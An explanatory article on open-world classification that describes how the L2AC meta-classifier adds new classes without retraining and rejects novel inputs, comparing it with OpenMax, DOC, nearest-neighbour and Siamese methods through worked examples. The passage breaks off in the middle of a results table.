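# Adding new classes to a classifier without retraining, and deciding whether an input is known or novel

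## What is asked of a classifier whose classes keep changing?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a list of classes. Developers usually train a neural network on labelled examples of every class, which makes the list part of the network, so they have to train again to change it. Fewer systems keep the list outside the network, as a collection of stored examples. The operator adds a class by storing some examples of it and removes a class by deleting its examples. A component trained beforehand on other classes compares each input with the stored examples and either assigns it to a class on the list or rejects it as belonging to none.

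*Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes two settings where new classes keep appearing. On Amazon, sellers keep listing products that fit no existing category, and on voice assistants such as Alexa, outside developers keep adding new skills. The assistant's classifier has to send each request to the right skill, detect requests that no skill covers, and incorporate new skills as they appear. Xu, Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to retrain the whole model for every addition.

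Suppose a shop has three categories, kettles, toasters and blenders, and a seller lists an air fryer. An ordinary network computes one raw score vⱼ per category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(j | x) = exp(vⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ)

If the air fryer scores 2 for kettles, 4 for toasters and 1 for blenders, the classifier labels it a toaster with probability 0.84. By design, the denominator sums over only these three categories, so their probabilities must add up to 1, leaving none for "none of these".

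The obvious fix is to reject any input whose top probability is low. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) tested this on ImageNet, a large image collection, and found that it helps somewhat, but only a small fraction of inputs from unfamiliar classes get a low probability for every class. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) had already explained why this happens in classifiers that score an input by its distance from the centre of each class. Softmax only compares the classes with one another, so an input far from all of them can still get a high probability for one. For example, suppose two class centres lie on a line at 0 and 2, and softmax is applied to minus half the squared distance. An input at 2, on the second centre, belongs to the second class with probability 0.88. An input at 10, far from both centres, belongs to it with probability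 above 0.999999.

### The task

At any moment the system has a known set S = {c₁, …, cₘ}, the m classes now on its list. Every other class is novel, and U = {cₘ₊₁, …} stands for all of them. Nobody can write U out in full. Xu and colleagues ask two things of the classifier:

1. For an input from a class in S, return that class; for an input from a class in U, return "reject".
2. When a class moves from U to S, keep doing this without retraining.

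Removing a class reverses this process. The class goes back to U, and the right answer for its inputs becomes "reject". The classifier thus has m + 1 possible outputs, including "reject". The reject class has no stored examples, and its members (air fryers, garden hoses, wedding invitations) may have nothing in common. Whether an input is novel also depends on the current list of known classes. If somebody stores a few air fryers between Monday and Tuesday, air fryers stop being novel, so a rejection rule tuned to Monday's list may be wrong a day later.

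The two requirements don't specify where the labels for a new class come from. Bendale and Boult's 2014 definition assumes that people label the rejected inputs before the system learns from them. *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*, Bing Liu's web page at the University of Illinois Chicago, also allows for software that finds the new classes among the rejected inputs automatically. *OpenHAIV* (2025), a framework for such systems, has a separate component for that discovery step.

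### Four problems with similar names

The literature on this subject is scattered over several research communities, whose terms overlap.

| Problem | Sorts inputs into known classes | Rejects inputs | Adds classes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | yes | yes, from novel classes | no |
| Class-incremental learning | yes | no | yes |
| Open-world learning | yes | yes, from novel classes | yes |
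| Out-of-distribution detection | usually | yes, novel classes and sometimes other unusual inputs | no |

In open-set recognition, the set of known classes is fixed at training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual experiment, which trains a model on K of a dataset's N classes and then tests it on all N. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive over time and the classifier must recognize every class so far, but every test input comes from a class it has already learned. The main hazard is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains only on the new classes loses its accuracy on the old ones. Open-world learning requires a classifier both to reject inputs from unknown classes and to learn new classes. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) calls these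 complementary parts of the same challenge and notes that researchers often test them under different protocols, which makes it hard to see how one affects the other.

Out-of-distribution detection is the loosest of the four terms. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) separate two ways in which an input can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a new class, as the air fryer does. Under covariate shift, it belongs to a known class but looks different, like a pencil sketch of a kettle when all the shop's kettle images are photographs. A shop would want its classifier to accept the sketch, but a hospital might prefer to reject any scan that looks unlike the training scans, whatever it shows. Yang and colleagues find that most research under this name concerns new classes, which makes it nearly the same problem as open-set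 recognition, but the benchmarks differ. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, such as six handwritten digits as known and four as novel. Out-of-distribution researchers tend to bring in a second dataset, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. A detector can do well on the second kind of test by picking up the change of dataset, so its scores are weak evidence that it can tell an air fryer from a toaster.

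Even the term "open-world learning" has no settled meaning. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, reserve it for systems that learn all their classes before deployment, and give their own name to systems that add classes later. Xu and colleagues apply the term to systems whose list of classes can change at any time.

### Embeddings, and learning to compare

A classifier with an editable list of classes needs a way to compare an input with stored examples. An encoder, usually a neural network trained on a large body of data, turns each input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. A good encoder gives similar things nearby embeddings. The simplest classifier that uses these embeddings is k-nearest-neighbours, which finds the k stored examples closest to the input and picks the most common class among them. Another version uses less memory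 and computation by storing one vector per class, called the prototype, which is usually the mean of the embeddings of that class's examples. Neither method needs training when a class is added. The system embeds the new examples and stores either those embeddings or their mean.

Neither rejects anything, either, since some stored example is always nearest. The standard remedy is a threshold on similarity. In the baseline that Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, describe, the system takes the input's embedding z, computes its similarity to every prototype μ_c, and keeps the best:

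s(x) = max over c of μ_c · z

If s(x) reaches a rejection threshold τ, the system assigns the input to the class with the best-matching prototype; otherwise it rejects the input. This rule meets both requirements above, so it is the baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat. It has two weaknesses. The encoder has to separate classes that were not in its training data, and the same τ has to work for both a compact class such as kettles and a varied one such as gifts.

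Few-shot learning studies classifiers that get only a handful of examples per class. In its standard task, called N-way, K-shot, the classifier gets K labelled examples of each of N classes (the support set) and must sort unlabelled inputs (the query set) into those classes. In a 5-way, 1-shot task, for example, it might get one labelled photograph of each of five bird species and have to sort more photographs of those species.

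Researchers often prepare a network for such tasks through meta-learning, which *Toward Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2025) describes as training on imitations of the task. The developer divides a set of base classes with plenty of labelled data into many small practice tasks, or episodes. In each episode, a program draws a few classes, sets aside a few examples of each as the support set, has the network sort other examples of the same classes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Because the classes change between episodes, memorising what a heron looks like helps little. The network has to get better at comparing an input with whatever examples are supplied, and that skill can carry over to classes outside the base set. In ordinary few-shot tasks, each query is guaranteed to belong to one of the N classes. Few-shot open-set recognition also allows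 queries from outside those classes, for example where a diagnostic system may meet a disease that none of its examples show.

### Three errors and five ways of scoring them

A classifier that can reject inputs can make three kinds of error. It can assign a novel input to a known class (a false acceptance), reject an input from a known class (a false rejection), or accept an input from a known class but assign it to the wrong one (a misidentification). These errors have different consequences. A voice assistant may carry out a command that nobody gave after a false acceptance, whereas after a false rejection the user only has to repeat the request or look for another way.

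The following invented test has 500 products and a known set of two classes.

| True class | Assigned to kettles | Assigned to toasters | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Toasters | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Novel products | 10 | 50 | 240 | 300 |

Two of the measures come from biometrics, where the known set is a database of enrolled people. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of novel inputs that the system accepts, here 60 of 300, or 0.20. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of known inputs that it rejects or misidentifies, here 35 rejected and 15 misidentified out of 200, or 0.25. A stricter threshold lowers the FPIR and raises the FNIR. Either rate means very little without the other, since a system that rejects everything has an FPIR of zero. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore compares identification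 systems by fixing the FPIR and reporting each system's FNIR at that setting.

Machine-learning papers more often report F1 scores. For one class, precision is the share of inputs assigned to it that belong there, recall is the share of its own inputs that the classifier assigned to it, and F1 is their harmonic mean. This works out as twice the number of correct assignments, divided by the number of inputs assigned to the class plus the number that belong to it. Kettles score 160/200 = 0.80. Toasters score 140/225 = 0.62, because the 50 novel products in their column ruin the precision. Rejection counts as a class of its own and scores 480/575 = 0.83. Macro F1 is the plain average over all m + 1 classes, here 0.75. Weighted F1 multiplies each class's score by its share of the test inputs before adding them up:

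weighted F1 = Σ_c (N_c / N) · F1_c

With 300 of the 500 inputs novel, the rejection class carries three fifths of the weight, and the result is 0.79.

Both averages depend on how many novel inputs the tester included. Doubling the last row of the table, with the same classifier and error rates, lowers macro F1 to 0.71 and raises weighted F1 to 0.80. Weighted F1 can also be misleadingly high for a useless system. Xu and colleagues test on 100 product classes with 50 test products each. In one of their settings, 25 classes are known, so three quarters of the inputs are novel. A program that rejected every product there would score 0.64 on weighted F1 and 0.03 on macro F1.

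The last measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Computing it properly requires the score behind each decision, not just the final decisions. If "rejected" and "accepted" were the only two scores, and ties counted as half, the invented test would give 0.81; graded scores usually give more. AUROC does not measure misidentification, so a classifier that labelled every kettle a toaster and every toaster a kettle could have the same AUROC as one that labelled them correctly. A high AUROC also does not show where an operator should set the threshold.

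### Methods before 2018

Bendale and Boult's 2014 paper gave the combined problem its formal definition and a first method, Nearest Non-Outlier. They wanted to limit what they call open space risk: of all the space in which a classifier accepts inputs, the fraction that lies far from any training example. Softmax does badly here, as the input at 10 showed. Their replacement gives class i a score proportional to

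1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖ / τ

where μᵢ is the class mean and W is a learned transformation that makes distances more informative. The score falls steadily with distance and reaches zero at radius τ. An input outside every class's radius is novel. Learning W took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but after that a new class cost one averaging of its examples. With 500 known and 500 novel ImageNet categories, the method improved on a nearest-mean classifier without rejection by almost 74%.

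So a system that could reject novel inputs and add classes without retraining existed early on, but it was crude. W came from the initial classes and never changed, the image features were hand-designed, and the system modeled each class as a ball of the same size around a single mean. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold with zero open space risk always exists, but they warn that at that threshold the classifier may accept hardly anything beyond its training examples.

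OpenMax, from their 2015 paper, brought rejection to deep networks. For each class, it averages the raw score vectors of the correctly classified training examples, then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. The fitted distribution converts a new input's distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for the class. OpenMax moves that share of the class's score to an extra "unknown" class. If the air fryer is an outlier among toasters with probability 0.75, roughly 3 of the toaster score's 4 points move to "unknown". Softmax on the new scores (2, 1 and 1 for the three categories, 3 for unknown) gives "unknown" a probability of 0.61, and the system rejects the air fryer. On a test of 80,000 images, including 15,000 from novel categories and 15,000 artificial ones made to fool networks, OpenMax beat a thresholded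 softmax by about 4.3%. It often missed novel classes that were close variants of known ones, such as another kind of shark. Tuning it required a sample of novel images, and adding a class required training because the known classes were the network's own outputs.

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016), an advance in class-incremental learning, keeps a fixed budget of stored examples and divides it equally among the classes, so a budget of 2,000 allows 100 per class for 20 classes and 20 per class for 100. It chooses each class's examples in order, each one bringing the running mean as close as possible to the true class mean, and removes examples from the end of the list when space runs short. It retrains the encoder with every batch of new classes, so adding a class takes more than editing a list of prototypes. The training uses the new data and the stored examples, with a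 penalty (distillation) for departing from the network's earlier outputs on the old classes. iCaRL assigns every input to the known class with the nearest prototype, and Rebuffi and colleagues call open-set recognition a related but distinct problem.

For text, Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, replaced softmax with one sigmoid per class, a function that squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1 without reference to the other classes. Each sigmoid learns to separate its own class from all the other known ones. Nothing forces the outputs to add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once, and then DOC rejects the document. Shu and colleagues also tightened the cut-off for each class. They take the probabilities that the trained network gives to a class's own training examples, mirror them around 1 to make a symmetrical bell curve, measure its standard deviation σᵢ, and set the threshold at

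tᵢ = max(0.5, 1 − 3σᵢ)

A class whose examples all score close to 1, with σᵢ = 0.1, gets a threshold of 0.7, while one with σᵢ = 0.2 stays at 0.5. Unlike OpenMax, DOC needs no novel examples for tuning. But a new class needs a new sigmoid, and the existing sigmoids were not trained with its examples as negatives. Shu and colleagues left the problem of learning new classes without retraining from scratch to future work.

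The same three researchers, joined by P. Yu, took it up the following year with L2AC, which compares each input with stored examples using a meta-classifier trained on other classes. They present earlier methods as solving either rejection or the addition of classes. That description fits OpenMax, iCaRL and DOC, but it fits Nearest Non-Outlier less well, because that method did both. It used one distance and one radius instead of L2AC's trained comparison.

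## How can a classifier accept a class it was never trained on?

L2AC, short for Learning to Accept Classes, learns to judge whether an input belongs to the same class as a handful of examples, whatever that class is, whereas a conventional classifier learns the features of specific classes, such as kettles and toasters. Xu and colleagues train it on hundreds of product categories and then use it on categories that were not in the training data. Its weights contain nothing specific to any of the known classes, so an operator can change which classes are known without changing the weights.

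L2AC has two main components, a ranker and a meta-classifier, and both work with embeddings from an encoder. For each known class, the ranker retrieves the k stored examples nearest to the input. The meta-classifier takes the input and the k examples of one class and returns the probability that the input belongs to that class. It runs once for each known class, always with the same weights.

### From an input to a decision

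In the product experiments, each input is a product description of at most 120 words. The encoder looks up each word in GloVe, a public table that lists 300 numbers per word, and feeds those numbers to a BiLSTM. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read. A BiLSTM reads the sequence in both directions and joins the two summaries, which here form the embedding. Xu and colleagues trained this encoder as an ordinary classifier on 400 products from each of 1,000 Amazon categories, then used it only to produce embeddings. They note that other encoders would also work.

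The known set consists only of a matrix of embeddings, with one row per stored example, and a class label for each row.

The ranker compares the input's embedding h with each stored embedding a by cosine similarity:

cos(h, a) = h · a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ranker sorts the examples within each class and keeps the top k. Xu and colleagues chose k = 5 and stored 100 examples per class. With 75 known classes, the ranker computes 7,500 cosines and passes on 375 examples.

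A class doesn't have to be compact, because the later steps use only the nearest examples. A gift category might contain mugs, candles and card games, and the mean of their embeddings may not be near any of them, so a prototype represents the class poorly. L2AC can still recognize a new candle as part of the category if a few stored candles are close to it.

The meta-classifier then compares the input with each retrieved example in a small matching network. In the formulas below, x and aᵢ stand for the embeddings of the input and of the i-th nearest example, and ⊕ joins two vectors end to end:

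s(x, aᵢ) = |x − aᵢ| ⊕ (x + aᵢ)

rᵢ = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · s(x, aᵢ) + b₁) + b₂)

The first line takes the absolute difference of the two embeddings, coordinate by coordinate, and joins it to their sum. The second passes the result through two layers of learned weights, with 512 values in between. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the sigmoid σ keeps the output between 0 and 1. The output rᵢ is a similarity score for this one example.

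The absolute difference measures how far apart the two embeddings are, and the sum indicates roughly where they lie. Suppose one pair of products has the values 0.1 and 0.3 on some coordinate, and another pair has 0.7 and 0.9. The difference is 0.2 for both pairs, but the sums are 0.4 and 1.6. The sum therefore lets the network learn that a gap of 0.2 matters in one region of the embedding space and hardly matters in another. Both operations give the same result if the input and the example change places, so the score can't depend on which came first. In the tests, most of the benefit came from the difference, and the sum added a little.

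At this point the class has k scores, listed from the nearest example to the k-th nearest. A second, very small BiLSTM turns them into one probability:

p(c | x, a₁, …, aₖ) = σ(W · BiLSTM(r₁, …, rₖ) + b)

The BiLSTM has one output for each reading direction. In a standard LSTM of that size, each direction has 12 weights and the final layer adds 3, so 27 numbers determine how the votes combine. Unlike an ordinary average, which counts the fifth-nearest example as much as the nearest, the BiLSTM can learn to weigh the pattern of scores, for example by treating one high score followed by four low ones as weak evidence. It receives only the list of scores, not the embeddings or the name of the class, so it applies the same voting rule to every class.

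In the last step, L2AC compares the m probabilities. If the highest is 0.5 or less, it rejects the input. Otherwise it assigns the input to the class with the highest probability. Xu and colleagues fixed the 0.5 cut-off in advance for every class, whereas DOC sets a separate one for each. As in DOC, the m probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low. Two can also be high at once, for instance when a shop lists both blenders and food processors.

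### An invented example

The products and numbers here are made up. A shop has three known classes, kettles, toasters and blenders, with several stored examples of each, and k is 3. A BiLSTM is awkward to compute by hand, so this weighted vote takes its place:

p = σ(4r₁ + 3r₂ + 2r₃ − 5)

Two products arrive, a travel kettle and an air fryer.

| Input | Compared with | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
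| Travel kettle | Kettles | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Travel kettle | Toasters | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Travel kettle | Blenders | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Air fryer | Kettles | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Air fryer | Toasters | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Air fryer | Blenders | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

For the travel kettle and the kettle class, the sum is 3.8 + 2.7 + 1.6 − 5 = 3.1, and σ(3.1) is 0.96. That is the highest of the product's three probabilities and above 0.5, so the system labels it a kettle.

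The air fryer scores 0.70 against the nearest toaster, perhaps because one of the shop's stored toasters is a toaster oven. If the system compared only the nearest example and applied the 0.5 rule to that score, it would label the air fryer a toaster. But the other two toasters are much less similar, which lowers the probability to 0.40. No class exceeds 0.5, so the system rejects the air fryer.

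The shop now adds air fryers as a fourth class. The encoder embeds a few of them, and the system appends the embeddings to the matrix. When the same air fryer arrives again, the ranker retrieves its three nearest neighbours in the new class, the matching network scores them at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75, and the vote comes to 0.93. The system accepts the product as an air fryer. No weights have changed. The figures in the table also stay the same, because the probability for toasters depends only on the input and the stored toasters.

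In a softmax classifier, a new class adds a term to the denominator and lowers the probability of every other class. In L2AC, a new class leaves the other probabilities unchanged. It can take inputs that the system used to reject or assign to an older class, but it can't make the system reject an input it used to accept, because adding a probability can't lower the highest one. The drawback is that each new class may also wrongly accept novel inputs.

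Deleting a class has the opposite effect. If the shop stops selling toasters and deletes that class, the system will reject most later toasters, though the air fryer class may accept a few toaster ovens. Storing more examples of an existing class has a less predictable effect, because a new example may displace one of the k nearest neighbours, which can then raise or lower the probability.

### Training on other classes

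The meta-classifier has to work for classes that don't exist yet, so Xu and colleagues train it on one set of classes, the meta-training classes, and test it on different ones. They treat each path from the top of Amazon's category tree to a leaf as one class and discard products that belong to several, which leaves 2,598 classes. They use 1,000 of these to train the encoder, another 1,000 for the meta-classifier, and 100 for the final test. They split the meta-classifier's 1,000 into 900 meta-training classes and 100 validation classes. Each of these classes has 100 products.

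Each training pair consists of a product q from a meta-training class c and a list of the k examples nearest to q within one class. If that class is c, the pair is positive and the correct output is 1. Otherwise, the pair is negative and the correct output is 0. Each product gets one positive pair and n negative pairs.

The negatives are hard examples from the wrong classes most similar to the product. To find these classes, the training program averages the embeddings in each meta-training class, computes the cosine between each average and q, and takes the n wrong classes with the highest values. For a kettle, these might be coffee makers, teapots and saucepans. Within each of these classes, the ranker again retrieves the k examples nearest to q.

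With n = 9, the number of pairs is

900 classes × 100 products × (1 + 9) pairs = 900,000

Xu, Liu and colleagues use the same arrangement on their code page, *Meta Open World Learning*. A run with n = 9 pairs each training product with ten classes, one positive and nine negative. At n = 14, the total number of pairs rises to 1.35 million. Pairing each product with all 899 other classes would give 81 million pairs, most of them trivial.

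Nine in ten of these pairs are negative, so a meta-classifier could do well on them without learning anything, by always returning a low probability. The training procedure therefore multiplies the error on the positive pair by n, which gives the positives and the negatives equal weight. For a network that returns the same probability for every pair, the value that minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss is 0.1 without the weighting and 0.5 with it.

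To reject an air fryer, the meta-classifier must return 0.5 or less for every known class. This is easy for garden hoses and wedding invitations, but the system is most likely to wrongly accept the air fryer as a toaster or another similar appliance. Hard negatives train the network on such cases, which random negatives seldom include because a class picked at random from 900 usually has little to do with the product. Once the network separates kettles from garden hoses, another such pair produces almost no error and hardly changes the weights.

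Xu and colleagues didn't test random negatives for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. On the validation classes, increasing n from 9 negatives to 14 raised weighted F1 by only 0.09 points. One likely reason is that the tenth to fourteenth most similar classes are already easy to tell apart from the product.

The validation classes were also used to choose k and when to stop training. They are separate from both the meta-training classes and the tested ones. This matters because a meta-classifier could get very good at comparing products within the 900 training classes and still do badly on other classes. Testing it on new products from the same 900 classes wouldn't reveal that weakness.

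### Nearest neighbours, Siamese networks and matching networks

L2AC is a relative of k-nearest-neighbours. Xu and colleagues list the differences: L2AC learns its measure of similarity, its way of voting and its rejection, and k-nearest-neighbours cannot reject. The last point is true only of the basic method. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a 2018 survey, describes an open-set version by Júnior and colleagues called OSNN. It finds the stored example u₁ nearest to an input s, then the nearest example u₂ that belongs to a different class, and divides the two distances:

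v = d(s, u₁) / d(s, u₂)

If v is at or below a threshold, OSNN gives the input the class of u₁. Otherwise, it rejects the input. A product 2 units from the nearest kettle and 8 from the nearest toaster has a ratio of 0.25 and is probably a kettle. If the distances are 6 and 8, the ratio is 0.75, and the product may be neither. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) notes that the developer has to set the threshold by trial, without any information about the novel classes, and that the decision depends on just two examples, so one outlier can make it wrong.

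The ratio also depends on the other classes on the list. If the shop adds toaster ovens to a list that already includes toasters, many toasters will have close neighbours in both classes. Their ratios will approach 1, and OSNN will start rejecting products it used to accept. This is a serious fault in a system whose list keeps growing. L2AC avoids it by evaluating each class separately.

Hand-set voting rules remain in use. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One-Time Training for All Grains*, describe GROW, a system that identifies the variety of each grain in a photograph. It stores a description of every reference grain, made up of 768 numbers from an image encoder and six measurements of the grain's shape. For a new grain, GROW retrieves the five most similar entries from the whole store. Each entry votes for its own variety with a weight of

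0.75^(rank − 1) × similarity

so at equal similarity the fifth neighbour counts about a third as much as the first. The variety with the most votes wins. To add a variety, the operator appends its descriptions, as in L2AC, which took 39 seconds on average against 4,153 for retraining on all varieties.

GROW has no rejection step, even though its paper's subtitle includes "open-set". It assigns a grain from a variety outside the store to whichever stored variety gets the most votes. GROW also ranks all the stored grains together to fill five places, so a variety with many stored grains has more chances to fill them. L2AC instead gives every class the same number of places, k.

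L2AC's matching network is closer to a Siamese network, which is two copies of one network with identical weights. Each copy turns one input into a vector, and the distance between the vectors measures how different the inputs are. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun applied the idea to faces in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. Their training reduces the distance between two photographs of the same person and increases it between photographs of different people. The increase is necessary because a network trained only to bring pairs together could map every face to the same point.

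They tested on 40 people who did not appear in the training data, so the network had to compare faces it could not have memorised. Their training images could form 71,628 same-person pairs and about 11 million different-person pairs. They used 140,000 pairs, half of each kind. This even split serves the same purpose as L2AC's weighting of n to 1.

A Siamese network can be used to reject inputs, although Xu and colleagues count such networks among the techniques that cannot. To check a claimed identity, Chopra and colleagues' system compares the new photograph with all the stored photographs of that person and accepts the claim if the smallest distance is below a threshold. This check accepts or rejects one class based on its examples. Repeating it for every enrolled person would give a simple open-set classifier with an editable list of people.

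The later version by Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov is more like L2AC in its mathematics, though it does lack rejection. Kricheli (2021) sets it out in *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition*:

p = σ(Σⱼ αⱼ |h₁ⱼ − h₂ⱼ|)

h₁ and h₂ are the vectors of the two images, and each αⱼ is a learned weight for one coordinate. The system compares the input with one stored image per class and picks the class with the highest p. L2AC also uses the sum of the embeddings, adds a layer between input and output, takes a vote over k examples and applies the 0.5 rule. It chooses its negative pairs by similarity, while Koch and colleagues sampled theirs at random.

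Matching Networks, which Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, share a name with L2AC's comparison step but are a different method. They compute the cosine between the input and every stored example, turn all the cosines into weights with softmax, and add up the weights for each class:

wᵢ = exp(cos(x, aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(x, aⱼ))

Softmax has the same weakness here as in an ordinary classifier, because its output depends only on the differences between the cosines. With one stored example in each of three classes, an input with cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 gets a probability of 0.40 for the first class. An input with cosines of 0.3, 0 and 0 also gets 0.40, though it resembles none of the stored examples, so no threshold on that probability can separate the two inputs. L2AC's meta-classifier works from the embeddings, so it can return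 a high value for the first input and a low one for the second.

Vinyals and colleagues also built a variant in which the embedding of each stored example depends on all the other stored examples. It raised accuracy by about two percentage points on miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 categories. That gain may not be worth it for an editable list, because adding a class would change the embeddings of all the examples already stored. By contrast, L2AC embeds each example only once.

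### What has to be true beforehand

The meta-classifier works only with embeddings. If the encoder gives an air fryer and a toaster oven the same vector, the meta-classifier will give them the same label, no matter how good it is or how many air fryers the shop stores. Xu and colleagues assume an encoder that "captures almost all features for text classification". Theirs picked the right category out of 1,000 for 81.76% of held-out products, but those products came from the categories it was trained on, so the figure doesn't measure how well it separates new categories.

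Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 randomly chosen categories from ImageNet, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on tasks that provided one example from each of five removed categories. They then repeated the experiment, removing the 118 dog categories instead.

| Method | Random new categories | New dog categories |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, nearest example | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Encoder trained on the other categories, nearest example | 87.6% | 59.8% |
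| Matching Networks | 93.2% | 58.8% |
| Network trained on all categories | about 99% | about 99% |

Chance accuracy is 20%. The last row shows that the breeds can be told apart in these photographs. Training a network to compare examples improved accuracy on random categories but slightly reduced it on dogs. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that the practice tasks were too easy, because those tasks used random categories, such as a bridge, a spider and a teapot, while the dog tasks required fine distinctions. They propose drawing the practice tasks from similar categories instead, much as L2AC takes its negatives from the most similar classes.

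But the encoder is an equally plausible cause. It was never trained to separate one dog breed from another, so it may have discarded the details that distinguish them. In that case, better practice tasks would help only if they also changed the encoder, as they could in Matching Networks. L2AC's hard negatives don't change it, because they train the meta-classifier on embeddings the encoder has already produced. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

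Xu and colleagues' test is closer to the random condition than to the dog condition. The encoder's classes, the meta-training classes and the test classes all come from one catalogue, so if phone cases were a test class, the training data may well have included other phone accessories. They report no test on a whole department missing from training.

Encoders much better than a BiLSTM on word vectors are now easy to get, and using one should help to keep new classes apart, but it won't necessarily make rejection safer. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) examined this in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, using photographs of 50 known and 50 novel types of aircraft. They put an ordinary softmax classifier on top of a frozen encoder and rejected inputs with low confidence. When they replaced an older encoder, ResNet50, with the stronger DINOv2, the share of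 known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among novel aircraft to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, the share accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. These last two figures cover different images, because each encoder leads to high confidence on different novel aircraft, and a softmax score is a weaker basis for rejection than L2AC's. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an encoder by its accuracy on known classes.

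Chen and colleagues' remedy resembles L2AC with the learning taken out. The classifier proposes a class, and the input then has to pass up to four hand-built tests for that class:

- its distance to the class's nearest examples is within a limit set for that class;
- it is clearly closer to those examples than to the examples of any other class;
- most of its nearest neighbours belong to the class;
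- it is closer to the class's mean than to any other mean.

The system uses only the weakest of the four test results, so a good result on one test can't compensate for failing another. It combines that result with a measure of how well the input fits the known data as a whole. On the aircraft, whose classes are very similar, it cut the share of confident novel inputs that it accepted to 7%, but it also rejected 70% of the known aircraft. Two of the four tests also compare the proposed class with competing classes, so adding a class can change the decision on inputs from old ones, as it can in OSNN.

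L2AC's second assumption is that there are enough meta-training classes to cover the features that distinguish later classes. Xu and colleagues had 900. *Text Classification with Novelty Detection* (Qin, Hu and Liu, 2020) tested L2AC with far fewer. Each test used ten classes, of which three, five or seven were known, and compared L2AC with DOC, which trains directly on the known classes. The scores are macro F1 in per cent.

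| Dataset | Method | 3 known | 5 known | 7 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THUCNews (Chinese news articles) | L2AC | 66 | 67 | 75 |
| THUCNews (Chinese news articles) | DOC | 67 | 67 | 69 |
| News Category (HuffPost headlines) | L2AC | 41 | 48 | 49 |
| News Category (HuffPost headlines) | DOC | 54 | 53 | 59 |

On the headlines, L2AC fell behind by 5 to 13 points. A shortage of meta-training classes doesn't easily explain this, because L2AC did better on THUCNews, where it had fewer of them. THUCNews has 14 classes, which left only four for meta-training, so Qin and colleagues had to reduce n to 3. On the headlines they kept n at 9, which requires at least ten meta-training classes. The length of the texts may matter more, since a headline gives the encoder much less text than an article. DOC also had 15,000 training examples for each known class on THUCNews and 3,000 on the headlines.

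Qin and colleagues' method, PM-Net, beat both. It also estimates whether two texts belong to the same class, and for each known class it averages the estimates over several stored examples, leaving out the highest and the lowest. Its better version feeds the word vectors of both texts into one network together, so it can compare individual words and phrases before either text becomes a single vector. L2AC compares the texts after that step, when this detail has been lost. PM-Net's advantage over L2AC is hard to interpret because PM-Net trained on pairs from the known classes themselves, with thousands of examples of each. Qin and colleagues didn't test it on a class added after training. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues varied the number of meta-training classes while keeping everything else the same, so how many L2AC needs is unknown.

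## How does this compare with a classifier retrained on every class?

Xu and colleagues compared L2AC with DOC, a classifier they retrained from scratch for each set of classes, on their Amazon product descriptions. L2AC did clearly better when few classes were known and about equally well when most were. One would expect DOC to be more accurate, because it learns directly from the examples of every known class and L2AC's weights never do.

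### The Amazon experiment

The test covered 100 product categories. The known set started with 25 of them and grew to 50, then 75. Products from the remaining categories counted as novel. Each known class came with 100 examples, which L2AC stored and DOC trained on. The test inputs were 5,000 other products, 50 from each category. When the known set grew, L2AC received the new examples and DOC was retrained from scratch. Every score is an average over ten runs with different starting weights.

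Xu and colleagues built several versions of DOC. DOC-CNN and DOC-LSTM take the words of a description as input and are trained entirely on examples of the known classes. DOC-Enc takes its embeddings from L2AC's encoder and trains only the layers on top. Each version uses either a cut-off of 0.5 or a separate threshold for each class, as designed by Shu and colleagues. The table marks versions with separate thresholds as "fitted". Scores are percentages, with weighted F1 first and macro F1 second.

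| Method | 25 known | 50 known | 75 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2AC (k = 5, n = 9) | 93.07 / 86.48 | 86.50 / 85.99 | 84.68 / 88.05 |
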